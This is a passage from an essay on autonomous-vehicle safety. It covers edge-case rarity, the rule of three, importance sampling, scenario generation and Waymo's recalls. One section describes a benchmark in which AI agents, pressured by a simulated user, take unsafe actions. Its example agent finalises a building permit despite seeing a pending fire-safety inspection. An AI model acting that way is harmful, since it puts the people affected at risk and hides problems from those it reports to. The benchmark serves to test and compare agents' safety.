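Recent field data confirm that difficult scenes are rare, but do not show how many kinds there are. In *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) searched 6,391,012 miles of driving logs at Waymo. Automatic filters flagged 6,888 miles, or about 0.1%, as unusual and challenging, and human reviewers kept about 30% of those, leaving 0.03% of the total. Surprises are rare in both of Koopman's fleets, which differ in how many kinds of surprise they encounter. Xu and colleagues sort their scenes into only 11 groups, which are too broad to count those kinds. One group, for debris and other rare objects, includes both animals and furniture, and another is called "Others".

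Some datasets have a long tail by definition. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) introduces a thousand nine-second driving scenes, chosen partly by ranking situations in an older dataset from common to rare and treating everything beyond the first 80% as the long tail. Night driving counts as part of the tail because 88% of the older scenes took place by day. Almost any collection of driving records would have a tail under this rule, so the rule can't determine whether the tail is heavy.

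Waymo's published crash counts don't help either. Waymo sorts injury crashes into broad groups, such as front-to-rear collisions (73) and crashes with cyclists (9). The smallest group listed has two crashes, so a Good–Turing estimate from these groups would put the chance of a new kind of crash at zero. That would be misleading, because the groups describe who hit whom, and crashes in the same group can have quite different causes.

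Outsiders can't make a much better estimate at present. *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (2025) describes software that automatically sorts failures into kinds, as the estimate requires. But its developers tested it on 1,500 dashcam videos of crashes and near misses by human drivers, because no failure logs from autonomous vehicles were publicly available.

Koopman attributes the recent rise in concern about edge cases to growing fleets, which drive more miles in more cities. That is plausible, but ten times as many miles would bring roughly ten times as many surprises whether the tail is heavy or light. The evidence for a heavy tail would be new kinds of incidents still appearing after years of repairs, and the public record does not settle whether that is happening.

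### The rule of three and RAND's 275 million miles

A developer can also set the kinds aside and ask about a single outcome, such as a death. Suppose the chance of a fatal crash is p per mile. The chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

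p ≈ 3/n.

This is the "rule of three". If nothing has happened in n trials, the true rate is probably below 3/n.

Kalra and Paddock did this calculation for cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND. The US road death rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles, and 3 ÷ (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) is about 275 million. A fleet would therefore have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its fatality rate is no worse than that of human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years. At the 2024 death rate of 1.20, the distance falls to 250 million miles.

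These are minimum distances because they assume a perfect record. After one death, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7 and the required distance rises to 435 million miles. After two deaths, it rises to about 578 million miles. Measuring a fatality rate like that of human drivers to within 20% would take about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles.

The argument predates robotaxis. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Ladkin (2025) complains that the RAND work does not cite its two predecessors in aerospace, by Butler and Finelli and by Littlewood and Strigini, from almost 25 years earlier.

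Kalra and Paddock thought it impossible to drive this far before releasing the cars to the public. Waymo has since driven nearly that distance, but while carrying passengers. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, puts its driverless total at 271 million miles by September 2026. The mileage alone does not meet RAND's benchmark, which requires a record without deaths, and Waymo's main safety figures do not separate deaths from serious injuries. The benchmark also covers motorcycles, trucks and rural highways, whereas Waymo compares itself with passenger cars on city streets. The evidence is already strong for more common outcomes. Through March 2026, Waymo's cars had 0.01 crashes involving a serious injury or death per million miles, compared with 0.23 for human drivers in the same areas.

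The rule of three suits unknown unknowns in that it applies to deaths from any cause, so nobody has to list the causes first. It works badly when applied to each kind of surprise separately. If a kind has not appeared in a billion miles, the rule shows only that its rate is below 3 per billion miles. The heavy-tail fleet has about 99,000 such kinds, and adding their bounds gives nearly 300 surprises per million miles, when the true figure is about one. To bound the total, a developer needs the Good–Turing estimate or a count of all surprises.

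### Why each update weakens the evidence

Both calculations treat the miles as repeated trials of one system. A robotaxi company changes its software all the time, so its total mileage is spread across many somewhat different versions. Suppose the current version has driven 20 million miles without a death. That record alone supports only an upper bound of 15 deaths per 100 million miles, nearly 14 times the human rate in the RAND calculation.

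Most updates leave most of the driving unchanged, so discarding all the earlier miles would be too strict. But those miles can't show that a particular update could not have made things worse, so somebody has to argue that separately. *Credible Autonomy Safety Argumentation* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) compares repeated testing to a pesticide, which leaves behind the pests that resist it. Similarly, a system debugged until it passes a set of tests is free only of the bugs those tests can find. Engineers therefore need fresh test data after a repair, because passing the old tests again is not enough.

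The heavy-tail fleet needs about a thousand repairs to remove 1% of its surprises, and each repair makes the earlier miles a little less relevant as evidence.

### The curse of rarity

The argument so far depends on engineers being able to fix whatever they find. Fixing a learning system usually means training it on examples, and rare events provide very few. In the heavy-tail fleet's log, a typical known surprise appears exactly once.

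Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, explain why adding more ordinary driving data doesn't help much. At each step of training a neural network, the program calculates a parameter adjustment from every example in a batch and applies the average. Suppose only a fraction ρ of the examples are safety-critical, and the adjustments from all the others average out to zero. The ordinary examples then add only random noise.

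Liu and Feng compare this average with one in which the program sets the ordinary examples' contributions to zero. Both point in the right direction on average, but the first has at least 1/ρ times the variance of the second. If one example in a million is critical, the variance is at least a million times as large and the typical error at least a thousand times. The factor of 1/ρ depends on the assumption that ordinary examples are as noisy as critical ones. Liu and Feng think this assumption fits best at the start of training, when the network's parameters are still random. Once the network handles ordinary driving well, ordinary examples may add much less noise, so the factor could be far smaller.

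The obvious remedy is to train mainly on critical moments, but someone has to identify them. The network needs both crashes and near misses in which the car acted correctly, so that it can learn what separates the two. Much of the recording before a crash may be ordinary driving that is of no use for training. Fatal crashes are also very scarce, at about one per 100 million miles for a car that drives as safely as a person. Simulation can produce rare events much faster, provided that a person or program specifies them.

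Rarity is a separate problem from the explosion of possible combinations, which Liu and Feng call the "curse of dimensionality". Deep learning has coped well with huge numbers of combinations in games such as Go, where a program can play as many games as needed and every game ends in a win or a loss. Driving also involves a huge number of combinations, but nearly all of the feedback is that nothing happened.

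### How much of the tail matters

In Koopman's arithmetic, each repair fixes one kind of surprise, but one fix to a learning system may cover many, as noted earlier. If each of the heavy-tail fleet's 995 repairs also fixed 49 unseen kinds, with no overlap, the repairs would remove almost 50,000 kinds in total and double the distance between surprises to about 2 million miles. If each repair covered a few hundred kinds, the ceiling would nearly disappear. A developer could measure this wider effect by making repairs based on the first half of its log, then replaying the surprises from the second half and counting how many the repaired system handles. The arithmetic also treats every repair as successful, but repairs can fail to fix the problem they target, as in Waymo's school-bus and closed-lane recalls.

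The two-fleet example counts every surprise equally, but surprises differ in severity. In 41% of the collisions Waymo reports between vehicles or with objects, a vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mph. If most of the heavy tail consists of collisions this minor, its main consequence is repair costs. Foretellix's *ADS residual risk* (2021), a blog post from a maker of testing tools, objects to species-counting methods because they leave out severity. Calculating residual risk requires multiplying the probability of each remaining problem by its severity and adding up the results, and no one knows the severity of a problem that has never occurred. Böhme agreed, in correspondence with Foretellix, that the method needs extending to cover severity and the fixes people make between tests. Pal and colleagues offer a version that weights each kind of surprise by its consequences, but somebody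 still has to guess the weights for unseen kinds.

Assuming that unseen events are mild would be risky. Koopman compares severe crashes to lottery jackpots. Anyone who estimated a lottery's payouts from a million tickets would probably see no jackpot and get the most important part wrong. Similarly, a log can contain many minor surprises while the worst ones are too rare to have appeared.

Society may also accept some surprises if the total harm is low enough. A fleet with a very heavy tail could still hurt fewer people than the drivers it replaces, because human drivers also fail in edge cases and crash for many ordinary reasons. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study of about 50 million miles in which Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06.

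How low the risk must be depends on the standard. Koopman (2023), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Autonomous Vehicles?*, lists several, including "minimum endogenous mortality", under which a new system may add only slightly to the risk of death that people already face. Another, "as low as reasonably practicable", is more demanding in one way, because even a developer whose cars are safer than human drivers must keep reducing the risk until further measures would cost far more than they are worth. For the heavy-tail fleet, another billion miles of driving and fixing problems would probably fail that test, and the money would be better spent on helping the cars detect situations they can't handle.

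## Generating rare driving scenarios in simulation

A simulated car can encounter a near-crash every few seconds, so developers use simulators to look for rare failures without waiting for them on the road. In a post about its newest simulator, Waymo (2026) reported that by February 2026 its cars had driven nearly 200 million miles without a human driver and billions more in simulation. Simulated miles are useful only if they contain the right events, so their value depends heavily on how developers choose what to simulate.

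### From a sentence to a single run

Engineers usually start with a functional scenario, a description in words such as "a car overtakes the robotaxi, merges close in front of it and brakes hard". ASAM's *Workflows for safety engineers* explains how to turn such a description into something a simulator can run. The engineer removes incidental details, for example by asking whether a truck or a motorcycle could cause the same problem, then adds a context, such as a highway in poor visibility, and a condition that marks the hazard, such as a gap of less than 1 metre at more than 10 km/h.

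A logical scenario adds ranges of numbers to a description of a driving situation. Choosing one value from each range produces a concrete scenario, which is a single simulation run.

| Level | Content |
|---|---|
| Functional | A vehicle cuts in ahead of the robotaxi and brakes hard |
| Logical | Speed 15–30 m/s, gap 5–40 m, braking 3–8 m/s² |
| Concrete | Speed 25 m/s, gap 10 m, braking 6 m/s² |

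Suppose the robotaxi and the vehicle in front travel at the same speed, and the robotaxi brakes equally hard but half a second later. At 25 m/s it covers 12.5 metres in that half-second, so the gap would need to be more than 12.5 metres to avoid a crash. With a gap of 10 metres, it crashes. In this calculation, the outcome depends on speed and gap but not on how hard the vehicles brake. ASAM recommends a sensitivity analysis to find out which parameters matter, so that engineers can focus their simulation runs on those.

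ASAM also describes how to cover a whole ODD. Engineers divide each condition into classes, such as visibility below 50 metres and from 50 to 150 metres, and generate scenarios for the combinations. But they must still fill the ODD with signs, obstacles, road users and manoeuvres from catalogues, which can have gaps like any other list of hazards.

### Sampling from traffic data

The most direct way to choose simulation runs is to imitate real traffic. Developers record how people follow other cars, merge and brake, fit a model to the records, and have the simulator sample values from it. If the model is accurate, the failure rate in the simulator estimates the failure rate on the road, but almost every run is uneventful.

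Let P be the probability that a run ends in failure. In n runs the number of failures averages nP and typically varies by about √(nP), so the relative error of the estimate is

√(nP) / nP = 1/√(nP).

A relative error of 10% therefore requires about 100 failures. If P is one in a million, the developer needs about 100 million runs.

Importance sampling reduces this number by making dangerous runs more common and then correcting for having done so. Let p(x) be the probability of run x in the traffic model, and let I(x) be 1 if the run ends in failure and 0 if it does not. For any other distribution q that can produce every failure,

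P = Σ p(x) I(x) = Σ q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × I(x).

The second sum is an average over runs drawn from q, so the developer can estimate it by drawing runs from q, giving each failure the weight p(x)/q(x), and dividing the total weight by the number of runs. Suppose q raises the failure rate from one in a million to one in 100 and makes every failure more likely by the same factor. Each failure then has a weight of 10⁻⁶/10⁻² = 0.0001, and about 10,000 runs produce the 100 failures needed. The estimate is 100 × 0.0001 ÷ 10,000, or one in a million, which matches the true rate.

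Equal weights are the ideal case. In this example, one failure that was only 100 times as common under q would have a weight of 0.01, as much as the other hundred failures combined, and would double the estimate. Weights become more uneven as runs get longer and more complex, because each weight is a product of ratios, one for every decision by every other vehicle. A ratio of 1.1 at each of 100 decisions gives a weight of nearly 14,000, while a ratio of 0.9 gives about 0.00003. Liu and Feng note that the variance can grow exponentially with the number of variables, which long limited the method to simple scenarios.

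Importance splitting is another method, and it leaves the natural probabilities of events unchanged. The simulator copies any run that passes a danger threshold and continues the copies separately. For example, a run might have to pass three thresholds to reach a one-in-a-million crash, with one run in 100 passing at each stage. With 10,000 runs per stage, or 30,000 in total, the estimated crash probability has an error of roughly 17%. The method needs good thresholds, which are hard to find in complicated traffic.

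Importance sampling has a more serious flaw for unknown unknowns, because the second sum includes only runs that q can produce. If q assigns zero probability to some kind of failure, that failure will never appear, however many runs the developer makes. Suppose half of the one-in-a-million risk comes from flooded roads, which q never draws. The estimate will settle at one in 2 million, and additional runs will only increase the developer's confidence in that incorrect estimate.

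Developers can guard against this by giving every run that is possible in the traffic model a nonzero probability under q. This does not help if the traffic model contains no water, because runs with water then have zero probability under p too. The mathematics guarantees agreement only with the traffic model, so the guarantee does not cover anything the model leaves out.

### Dense reinforcement learning

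In 2023, Feng, Sun and colleagues used AI to find a good q for realistic traffic (*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*). The vehicles around the test car drive normally except at a few selected moments, when a selected vehicle makes a dangerous move. Since most decisions keep their natural probabilities, most of the ratios in the weight equal 1 and the product stays manageable.

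Feng and colleagues used reinforcement learning to choose those moments. In this method, a program tries actions and adjusts itself according to a reward, which here favoured traffic that made the crash estimate less noisy. To get around the curse of rarity, they deleted the uncritical moments from the training data and joined the critical ones together, which is why the method is called "dense" reinforcement learning. On a simulated two-lane highway, this removed 99.78% of the time steps.

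In their basic experiment, a simulated car drove 400 metres at a time. It crashed about 1.6 times in 10 million drives in natural traffic and about once in 300 drives in the trained traffic. After weighting, the trained traffic gave the same crash rate as natural traffic, within the precision of the experiment, and the types and severities of crash also matched. Estimating the crash rate to within 30% took 91,000 drives on average in the trained traffic and 190 million in natural traffic, about 2,100 times as many.

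The speed-up is large but much smaller than the roughly 20,000-fold increase in crashes. At the 90% confidence level that Feng and colleagues used, a 30% margin would require about 30 equally weighted crashes, or some 9,400 drives in the trained traffic. The actual number of drives needed was about ten times higher because the crashes had uneven weights.

Feng and colleagues then tested a real car, a Lincoln MKZ hybrid running the open-source driving software Autoware, on a highway track and an urban track. The car drove on the track while a simulator added virtual vehicles to what it perceived. The crash estimates took about 156 tests on the highway track and 117 on the urban track, compared with an estimated 25 million and 21 million tests in natural traffic for the same precision. Nobody could run that many tests on a track as a check.

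The simulation results are good evidence that the weighting works. However, the "natural" traffic was a simulation built from driving data, and Feng and colleagues define an unbiased estimate as one that agrees with it. They varied only the movements of other vehicles and the shape of the road, so flooding, fog and hand-held stop signs had zero probability in both p and q. Feng and colleagues suggest that more data could add conditions such as weather.

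*TeraSim* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up from the same University of Michigan group, widens the range. It presents an open-source traffic simulator with weather, roadworks, pedestrians and cyclists. Each hazard among road users has a trigger, a behaviour and a probability. For example, a driver within 20 metres of a vehicle moving at least 5 m/s slower may run into the back of it. Road users react to one another, so a closed lane can lead to congestion and then to a crash that nobody scripted. In this sense the simulator can uncover unknown events, which is the aim stated in the paper's subtitle, but its developers still specify the roadworks and the dangerous driving behaviours.

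### Searching for failures

A developer who needs examples of failures but not a failure rate can drop the weights and search for failures directly. Feng and colleagues did this in a separate experiment, in which a neural network controlled the eight vehicles nearest the test car. Each vehicle had 33 possible actions every tenth of a second, so there were about 1.4 trillion combinations at each step. The network received 20 points for causing a crash and nothing otherwise. It learned to cause crashes with dense reinforcement learning but not with the ordinary kind. In one crash, three vehicles surrounded the test car and hit it.

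Adaptive stress testing searches for a system's most likely failure, because engineers learn little from a crash that no driver could have escaped. The method was first used on aircraft collision-avoidance systems. Koren, Alsaif, Lee and Kochenderfer applied it to self-driving cars in a 2018 paper, using a simulated car that approaches a pedestrian crossing. The search program disturbs the pedestrians' movements and the car's sensor readings. Its reward at each step is the logarithm of the disturbance's probability, and it receives a large penalty if the run ends without a collision.

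Adding logarithms of probabilities corresponds to multiplying the probabilities, so the most probable sequence that ends in a collision gets the best total score. Suppose a collision occurs when a pedestrian steps out early, which happens once in 1,000 crossings, and a sensor briefly misplaces the pedestrian, which happens once in 100. If the two events are independent, they occur together once in 100,000 crossings. The search would rank this failure above a one-in-a-billion case of a pedestrian sprinting under the wheels. The ranking depends on the accuracy of the assumed probabilities, and the search cannot find failures that require disturbances the program cannot make.

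Smith's *Quantifying Safety Knowns and Unknowns* describes BreakPoint, a tool built by the self-driving truck company Kodiak. The tool adds realistic errors to the signals inside the driving software and steers its search towards collisions. According to Smith, it revealed within minutes that the perception system could misjudge the speed of stalled vehicles, a failure that Kodiak estimates would occur once in tens of thousands of miles of driving.

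Like the models of error patterns described earlier, BreakPoint shows which errors are dangerous, but engineers still have to work out what would cause those errors on the road and how often they would occur.

### Simulators that learn to generate scenes

The Waymo World Model, announced in February 2026, simulates what a car's sensors would detect. Waymo says most driving simulators are trained only on driving data their developers have collected. Waymo instead started with Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a very large and varied collection of videos, and trained it further to produce both camera images and matching lidar readings.

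Engineers can control the simulation by changing what the car does in a recorded drive, rearranging the road layout and other road users, or describing a scene in words. They can also convert an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of how Waymo's sensors would have recorded the same place. Older methods that reconstruct a recorded scene fail when the car strays far from the original route, because the recording doesn't include the view from there. A generative model fills in the missing view.

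Waymo's demonstrations show that its simulation model can generate a wide range of scenes, including an elephant, a tornado, a tumbleweed the size of a car, a pedestrian dressed as a T-rex, and a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture. Waymo writes that such scenes prepare its cars for rare situations, but the announcement doesn't give the number of failures found with the model or crash rates with and without it, so there is no public measurement of its safety benefit.

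Generated scenes may also be inaccurate. Sun and colleagues reviewed earlier video-generating models and found that they often produced unrealistic behaviour and physics, and that these errors became more common in longer runs. Waymo says that a more efficient version of its model can generate long scenes that remain highly realistic, and illustrates this with videos of freeway traffic and steep streets. A flood is harder to simulate accurately because the result depends on how deep the water is, how it scatters the lidar's light and when the tyres lose their grip, and a simulation could look convincing while getting all of these wrong.

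### Language models as scenario writers

In October 2026, Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026), in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, used language models to write test scenarios on a laptop. They tested a simulated robot in a circular room, which had to visit numbered tiles in order without hitting any obstacles. The process runs in a loop:

1. A language model reads descriptions of the room, the robot and the safety requirements, and writes four scenarios.
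2. A different model criticises them, and the first model revises them. Hodge and colleagues use two models because a single one was biased towards confirming its own work.
3. Ordinary software checks the format, and the simulator runs each scenario 50 times.
4. If the robot succeeds in 45 runs or fewer, hits obstacles more than 24 times or reaches under 75% of the tiles, the program requests similar scenarios. Otherwise it requests something unlike the recent ones.

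The researchers compared 512 scenarios from this loop with 512 from each of two random generators. The robot completed about 80% of its runs in the random scenarios, but it completed fewer and had more collisions in the model-written ones. The models' written descriptions helped the researchers group the failures. Dense clusters of obstacles near the starting point recurred among the worst cases, and the robot, which has no rear-facing sensor, could not tell when it was boxed in.

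Part of the gain may come from crowding rather than from the language models' designs. The models usually chose 10 obstacles and 20 tiles, the most allowed, whereas the random generators chose any number up to those limits. A third random generator, fixed at the maximums, would have shown how much of the difficulty came from crowding alone. The models also covered less of the room than random placement did, favouring the eight compass directions and patterns such as circles and blocking lines. Sometimes they exceeded the obstacle limit or made a hard scenario easy when refining it. Hodge and colleagues recommend using the loop alongside random generation. They have not yet tested it with moving obstacles or physical robots.

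Researchers who test software agents generate scenarios in a similar way. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) starts from a fixed taxonomy of 16 risk types, such as objective drift, in which an agent gradually abandons its original task. For each type, people wrote seven complete scenarios, and GPT-5.4 then wrote 100 more, of which an automated filter selected 60. The total is 1,072 scenarios, of which people wrote 112.

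In each scenario, the agent works with simulated tools while another model plays a user who pushes it to cut corners. In one, the agent has to update a building permit. The permit's summary lists every inspection as passed, but the underlying records show that a fire-safety inspection is still pending. In the example Jia and colleagues print, the agent reads those records, gives in to deadline pressure and finalises the permit anyway.

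A judge model rated the behavior of twelve agents as unsafe in 47.1% of episodes on average. The rate was below 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and above 80% for Llama 3.3 70B. In a smaller experiment with 180 scenarios, allowing ten turns instead of four raised the rate from 43.3% to 49.4%. These judgements are somewhat uncertain, since human labels matched the judge model's 78% of the time and pairs of people agreed 80% of the time.

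The 47.1% figure is a failure rate under q, as defined above. Nobody has supplied p, the probability of each situation in real use, so the figure can't be reweighted to give an expected failure rate after release. Replaying real conversations, described in a later section, is one way to get closer to p.

The taxonomy also limits what the test can discover. People who checked a sample of the generated scenarios marked a scenario down if it didn't match its assigned type of risk. The judge is supposed to label an episode unsafe only if the agent takes the risky action defined for that scenario. An agent that caused a type of harm outside the taxonomy's sixteen could therefore pass. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that their scenarios cannot cover every failure in real use. The collection is better suited to comparing agents on known types of risk.

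### Recombination and knowledge from outside driving

Generators can only recombine what their makers or their data can represent, but many dangerous situations are such recombinations. A simulator with workers, poles and signs could produce the scene of the worker holding a loose stop sign before anyone had thought of it. Simulation can also expose failures whose causes engineers do not suspect. For example, a simulator that accurately rendered pedestrians in clothes of many colours could have revealed the problem with yellow clothing that Koopman's team found.

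Models trained on varied videos weaken the objection further, because they add knowledge from outside driving. Waymo's World Model could generate an elephant without needing Waymo's fleet to encounter one. In importance sampling terms, this training shrinks the region where the proposal distribution q is zero. It cannot show that the region is empty, and developers have no list of the scenarios that remain in it.

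In Waymo's demonstrations of wholly synthetic scenes, the model works from a written description, so someone must first think of the rare event, such as an encounter with an elephant. A language model could write the descriptions, but Hodge and colleagues report that small models tend to repeat a few themes. Larger ones may do better. A broadly trained scene generator also doesn't provide reliable estimates of how often events occur, because people film tornadoes far more readily than damp roads.

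### Comparing generated scenarios with later failures

These arguments would matter less if developers knew how often generated scenarios include failures that later happen on the road. A flood in Texas shows why checking this is appealing and why it needs care. On April 20, 2026, about ten weeks after Waymo showed its simulated flooded cul-de-sac, an empty Waymo car slowed, then drove into deep water on a road with a 40 mph limit. ABC7 News' *Waymo recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road* (2026) reports that the resulting recall covered up to 3,791 vehicles.

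According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, Waymo's cars had a defect that meant they might slow but not stop on faster roads after detecting a flooded lane they might be unable to cross. NHTSA notes that Waymo tightened its weather restrictions and updated its maps while it worked on a full remedy.

The cul-de-sac scene should not be counted as a successful prediction. Waymo has not said that it used the scene to test the car, and a still, flooded street differs from a fast road with water across it. A successful prediction would require a run before the accident in which the car faced the same kind of situation and responded in the same wrong way. The accident does not show that generated scenes are useless, however. The World Model could evidently depict a flood, so a run at 40 mph that counted entering deep water as a failure might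 have revealed the defect.

To test a generator properly, a developer would store its scenarios, and the simulated car's response to each, on a fixed date. The developer would also decide in advance what counts as a match between a scenario and a real failure, then collect the failures that fleets encounter over the following year. For comparison, random sampling and human analysts should get the same budget as the generator. The scoring would have to penalise false alarms, because a generator that produced millions of implausible crashes would match almost anything. If none of 20 later failures had a match, the rule of three would put the generator's true success rate below about 15%.

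Repairs complicate the test. If engineers fix a failure found in simulation, it may never occur on the road, so road records may omit the generator's best predictions. Kodiak's stalled-vehicle problem could be one of these. The developer can get around this by keeping a copy of the old software, replaying later road situations through it, and counting any failures, even if the repaired cars no longer make them. Such replays require sensor logs and old software versions, which companies have and outside researchers mostly do not.

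## Waymo's school-bus and closed-lane recalls

Developers can also start from a failure that has happened on the road. They search the fleet's recordings for similar moments, retrain or patch the software, and send the new version to every car. Engineers call this edge-case mining. Waymo's recalls of 2025 and 2026 are an unusually public test of it, because US rules require a manufacturer to describe each safety defect and its remedy to NHTSA. Waymo owns all its cars and a recall is usually a software update, so the cars don't go back to a garage.

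Two of the recalls concern school buses and freeway roadworks, neither of which is rare. In both cases, failures of the same general type continued after the repair.

### How a fleet searches its own logs

Suppose a driverless car passes a stopped school bus. The simplest way to find similar cases is to search the labels that the driving software stored at the time, such as "school bus within 30 metres", "red lights flashing" and "car moving". This is fast, but it only works if the software labelled the scene correctly. If the software mistook the school bus for an ordinary bus, the "school bus" label is missing and the search skips a case that engineers need.

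Engineers can get around this by comparing whole scenes. A neural network turns each recorded moment into a list of numbers, trained so that similar scenes get similar lists, and the engineers retrieve the moments closest to the failure. This can find a mislabelled bus, but two scenes may match because of the street layout rather than the danger. Engineers can also replay old recordings through a new version of the software and look for moments where it would act differently from the old one.

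Evidence from outside the car helps most when the car detected no problem. School buses can provide such evidence, which is unavailable in most edge cases. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) mentions that a bus in Austin, Texas, had cameras that film vehicles failing to stop for its extended stop arm.

After people check the examples, engineers use some to develop the fix and hold others back to test it. They also replay ordinary driving to check that the fix hasn't made anything else worse, then release the update in stages.

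### The school-bus recall

On September 22, 2025, a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. Waymo found this event through field monitoring, three days before the first related traffic citation. Waymo gives this account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

The cause was a change in how Waymo's cars predict what other road users intend to do, not a failure to recognise school buses. The change came in a software release dated August 20, which Waymo deployed widely in mid-September. The cars have features that keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses, and these features had not caused this problem before. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was in the way of that bus or another priority vehicle, and moved the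 car on.

Waymo changed the software's priorities so that staying stopped for a bus with flashing lights or an extended arm outranks getting out of another vehicle's way. More pictures of school buses would have been a poor remedy. Waymo sent the update to all affected cars between November 5 and 17, eight weeks after the first known event. In the meantime, the cars had received 12 citations. All 3,067 recalled vehicles already had the new software when Waymo filed the recall on December 10.

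Up to this point, edge-case mining had worked fairly well. Waymo noticed a rising rate of passes, found a specific cause and removed it. Media reports had meanwhile prompted NHTSA to open its own investigation on October 17, according to the agency's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

But the Austin school district reported another illegal pass on December 1, two weeks after the rollout ended, according to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school-bus passings in Texas*. A letter published by Government Technology describes a car that drove past a stopped bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The letter concluded that the software updates were "clearly not working as intended".

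The district also tried to supply examples by lending Waymo a parking lot and seven school buses of different makes for a four-hour session. Waymo brought two cars. A district official said two or three more violations followed. Koopman cites a Wired article of March 29, 2026 about this attempt as evidence that training on an edge case may not fix it.

The best-documented case of a Waymo car passing a stopped school bus after the remedy occurred in Austin on January 12, 2026. According to NTSB's preliminary account, the empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus during the stop, and there was no crash. The November remedy could not have prevented the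 remote assistant's error because it corrected the software's priorities.

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether an earlier remedy was adequate. NHTSA found that most of the incidents it identified came after Waymo finished the update on November 17, 2025 (Coglianese, 2026, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

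The software update may have reduced the rate of passes even though most of the incidents NHTSA counted came after it, because the period after the update is much longer than the period before. For example, if there were 12 passes in the eight weeks before the update and 18 in the 30 school weeks after it, 60% would have come after the update, but the weekly rate would have fallen from 1.5 to 0.6. Outsiders can't calculate the actual rates because NHTSA marked the total as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). The same blog reports that the Austin district documented 19 violations and Atlanta's public schools recorded six. These counts differ from the 12 citations in the recall filing partly because not every violation leads to a ticket.

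Waymo can measure the repair much more easily. By the rule of three, 3,000 encounters with stopped school buses and no illegal pass would show, with 95% confidence, that the cars fail in fewer than one encounter in 1,000. If each of the 2,895 cars met one such bus per school day, the fleet would reach 3,000 encounters in just over a day. The encounters would have to be varied, and someone would have to check them without relying on the car's own labels. Still, for an edge case this common, a developer should know within weeks whether a repair has worked across the whole class of situations.

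### Closed lanes and hand signals

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo describes 13 entries into freeway construction zones in April and May 2026. In Phoenix, one car on April 11 and five on April 19 drove past signs marking the ramps as closed. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo attributes the Bay Area entries to software that failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

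The resulting June recall covered 3,871 vehicles. The new software was supposed to recognise construction zones better, rank them above other freeway hazards, and slow the car whenever it might be in one. Waymo also improved its advance information about planned closures and gave remote assistants more ways to help a car that had entered one. The company began resuming freeway driving on June 25.

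The table follows the cycle of restriction, repair and renewed failure through the rest of the year.

| Date in 2026 | Measure | Next reported entries into closed lanes |
|---|---|---|
| From April 20 | Freeway restrictions until Waymo had better handling of planned closures | Seven cars on May 18 |
| From May 19 | Freeway restrictions, then new software and a return from June 25 | Eight incidents, October 1 to November 6 |
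| November 6 | Update meant to reduce exposure to closed lanes | Three cars on November 9 |
| From November 11 | California ban, followed by Waymo's pause in its other freeway markets | – |

Rivers (2026), *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports the autumn figures from Waymo's next recall filing. Wilkins (2026), *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, quotes the same filing and reports the November 6 update. Press accounts don't all agree on the dates. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, dates an entry by three cars near Burlingame to November 5, so it is either one of the events before the update or the November 9 event with a different date.

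The pace hardly changed, with 13 entries in the 38 days from April 11 to May 18 and 11 incidents in the 40 days from October 1 to November 9. The rates aren't directly comparable, because the fleet had grown, restrictions interrupted the spring period, and the number of freeway miles is not public. The 13 spring entries also happened on only three days. Several cars running the same software can misinterpret the same closure in a row, so there were fewer distinct situations than entries.

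On November 6, California Highway Patrol officers were running a "traffic break" on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. In a traffic break, a patrol car with its lights on weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back, usually so a crew can clear something from the road ahead (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions*). A Waymo car tried to overtake and briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked it.

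California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways effective November 11, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo must show that the cars can handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions before they can return (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

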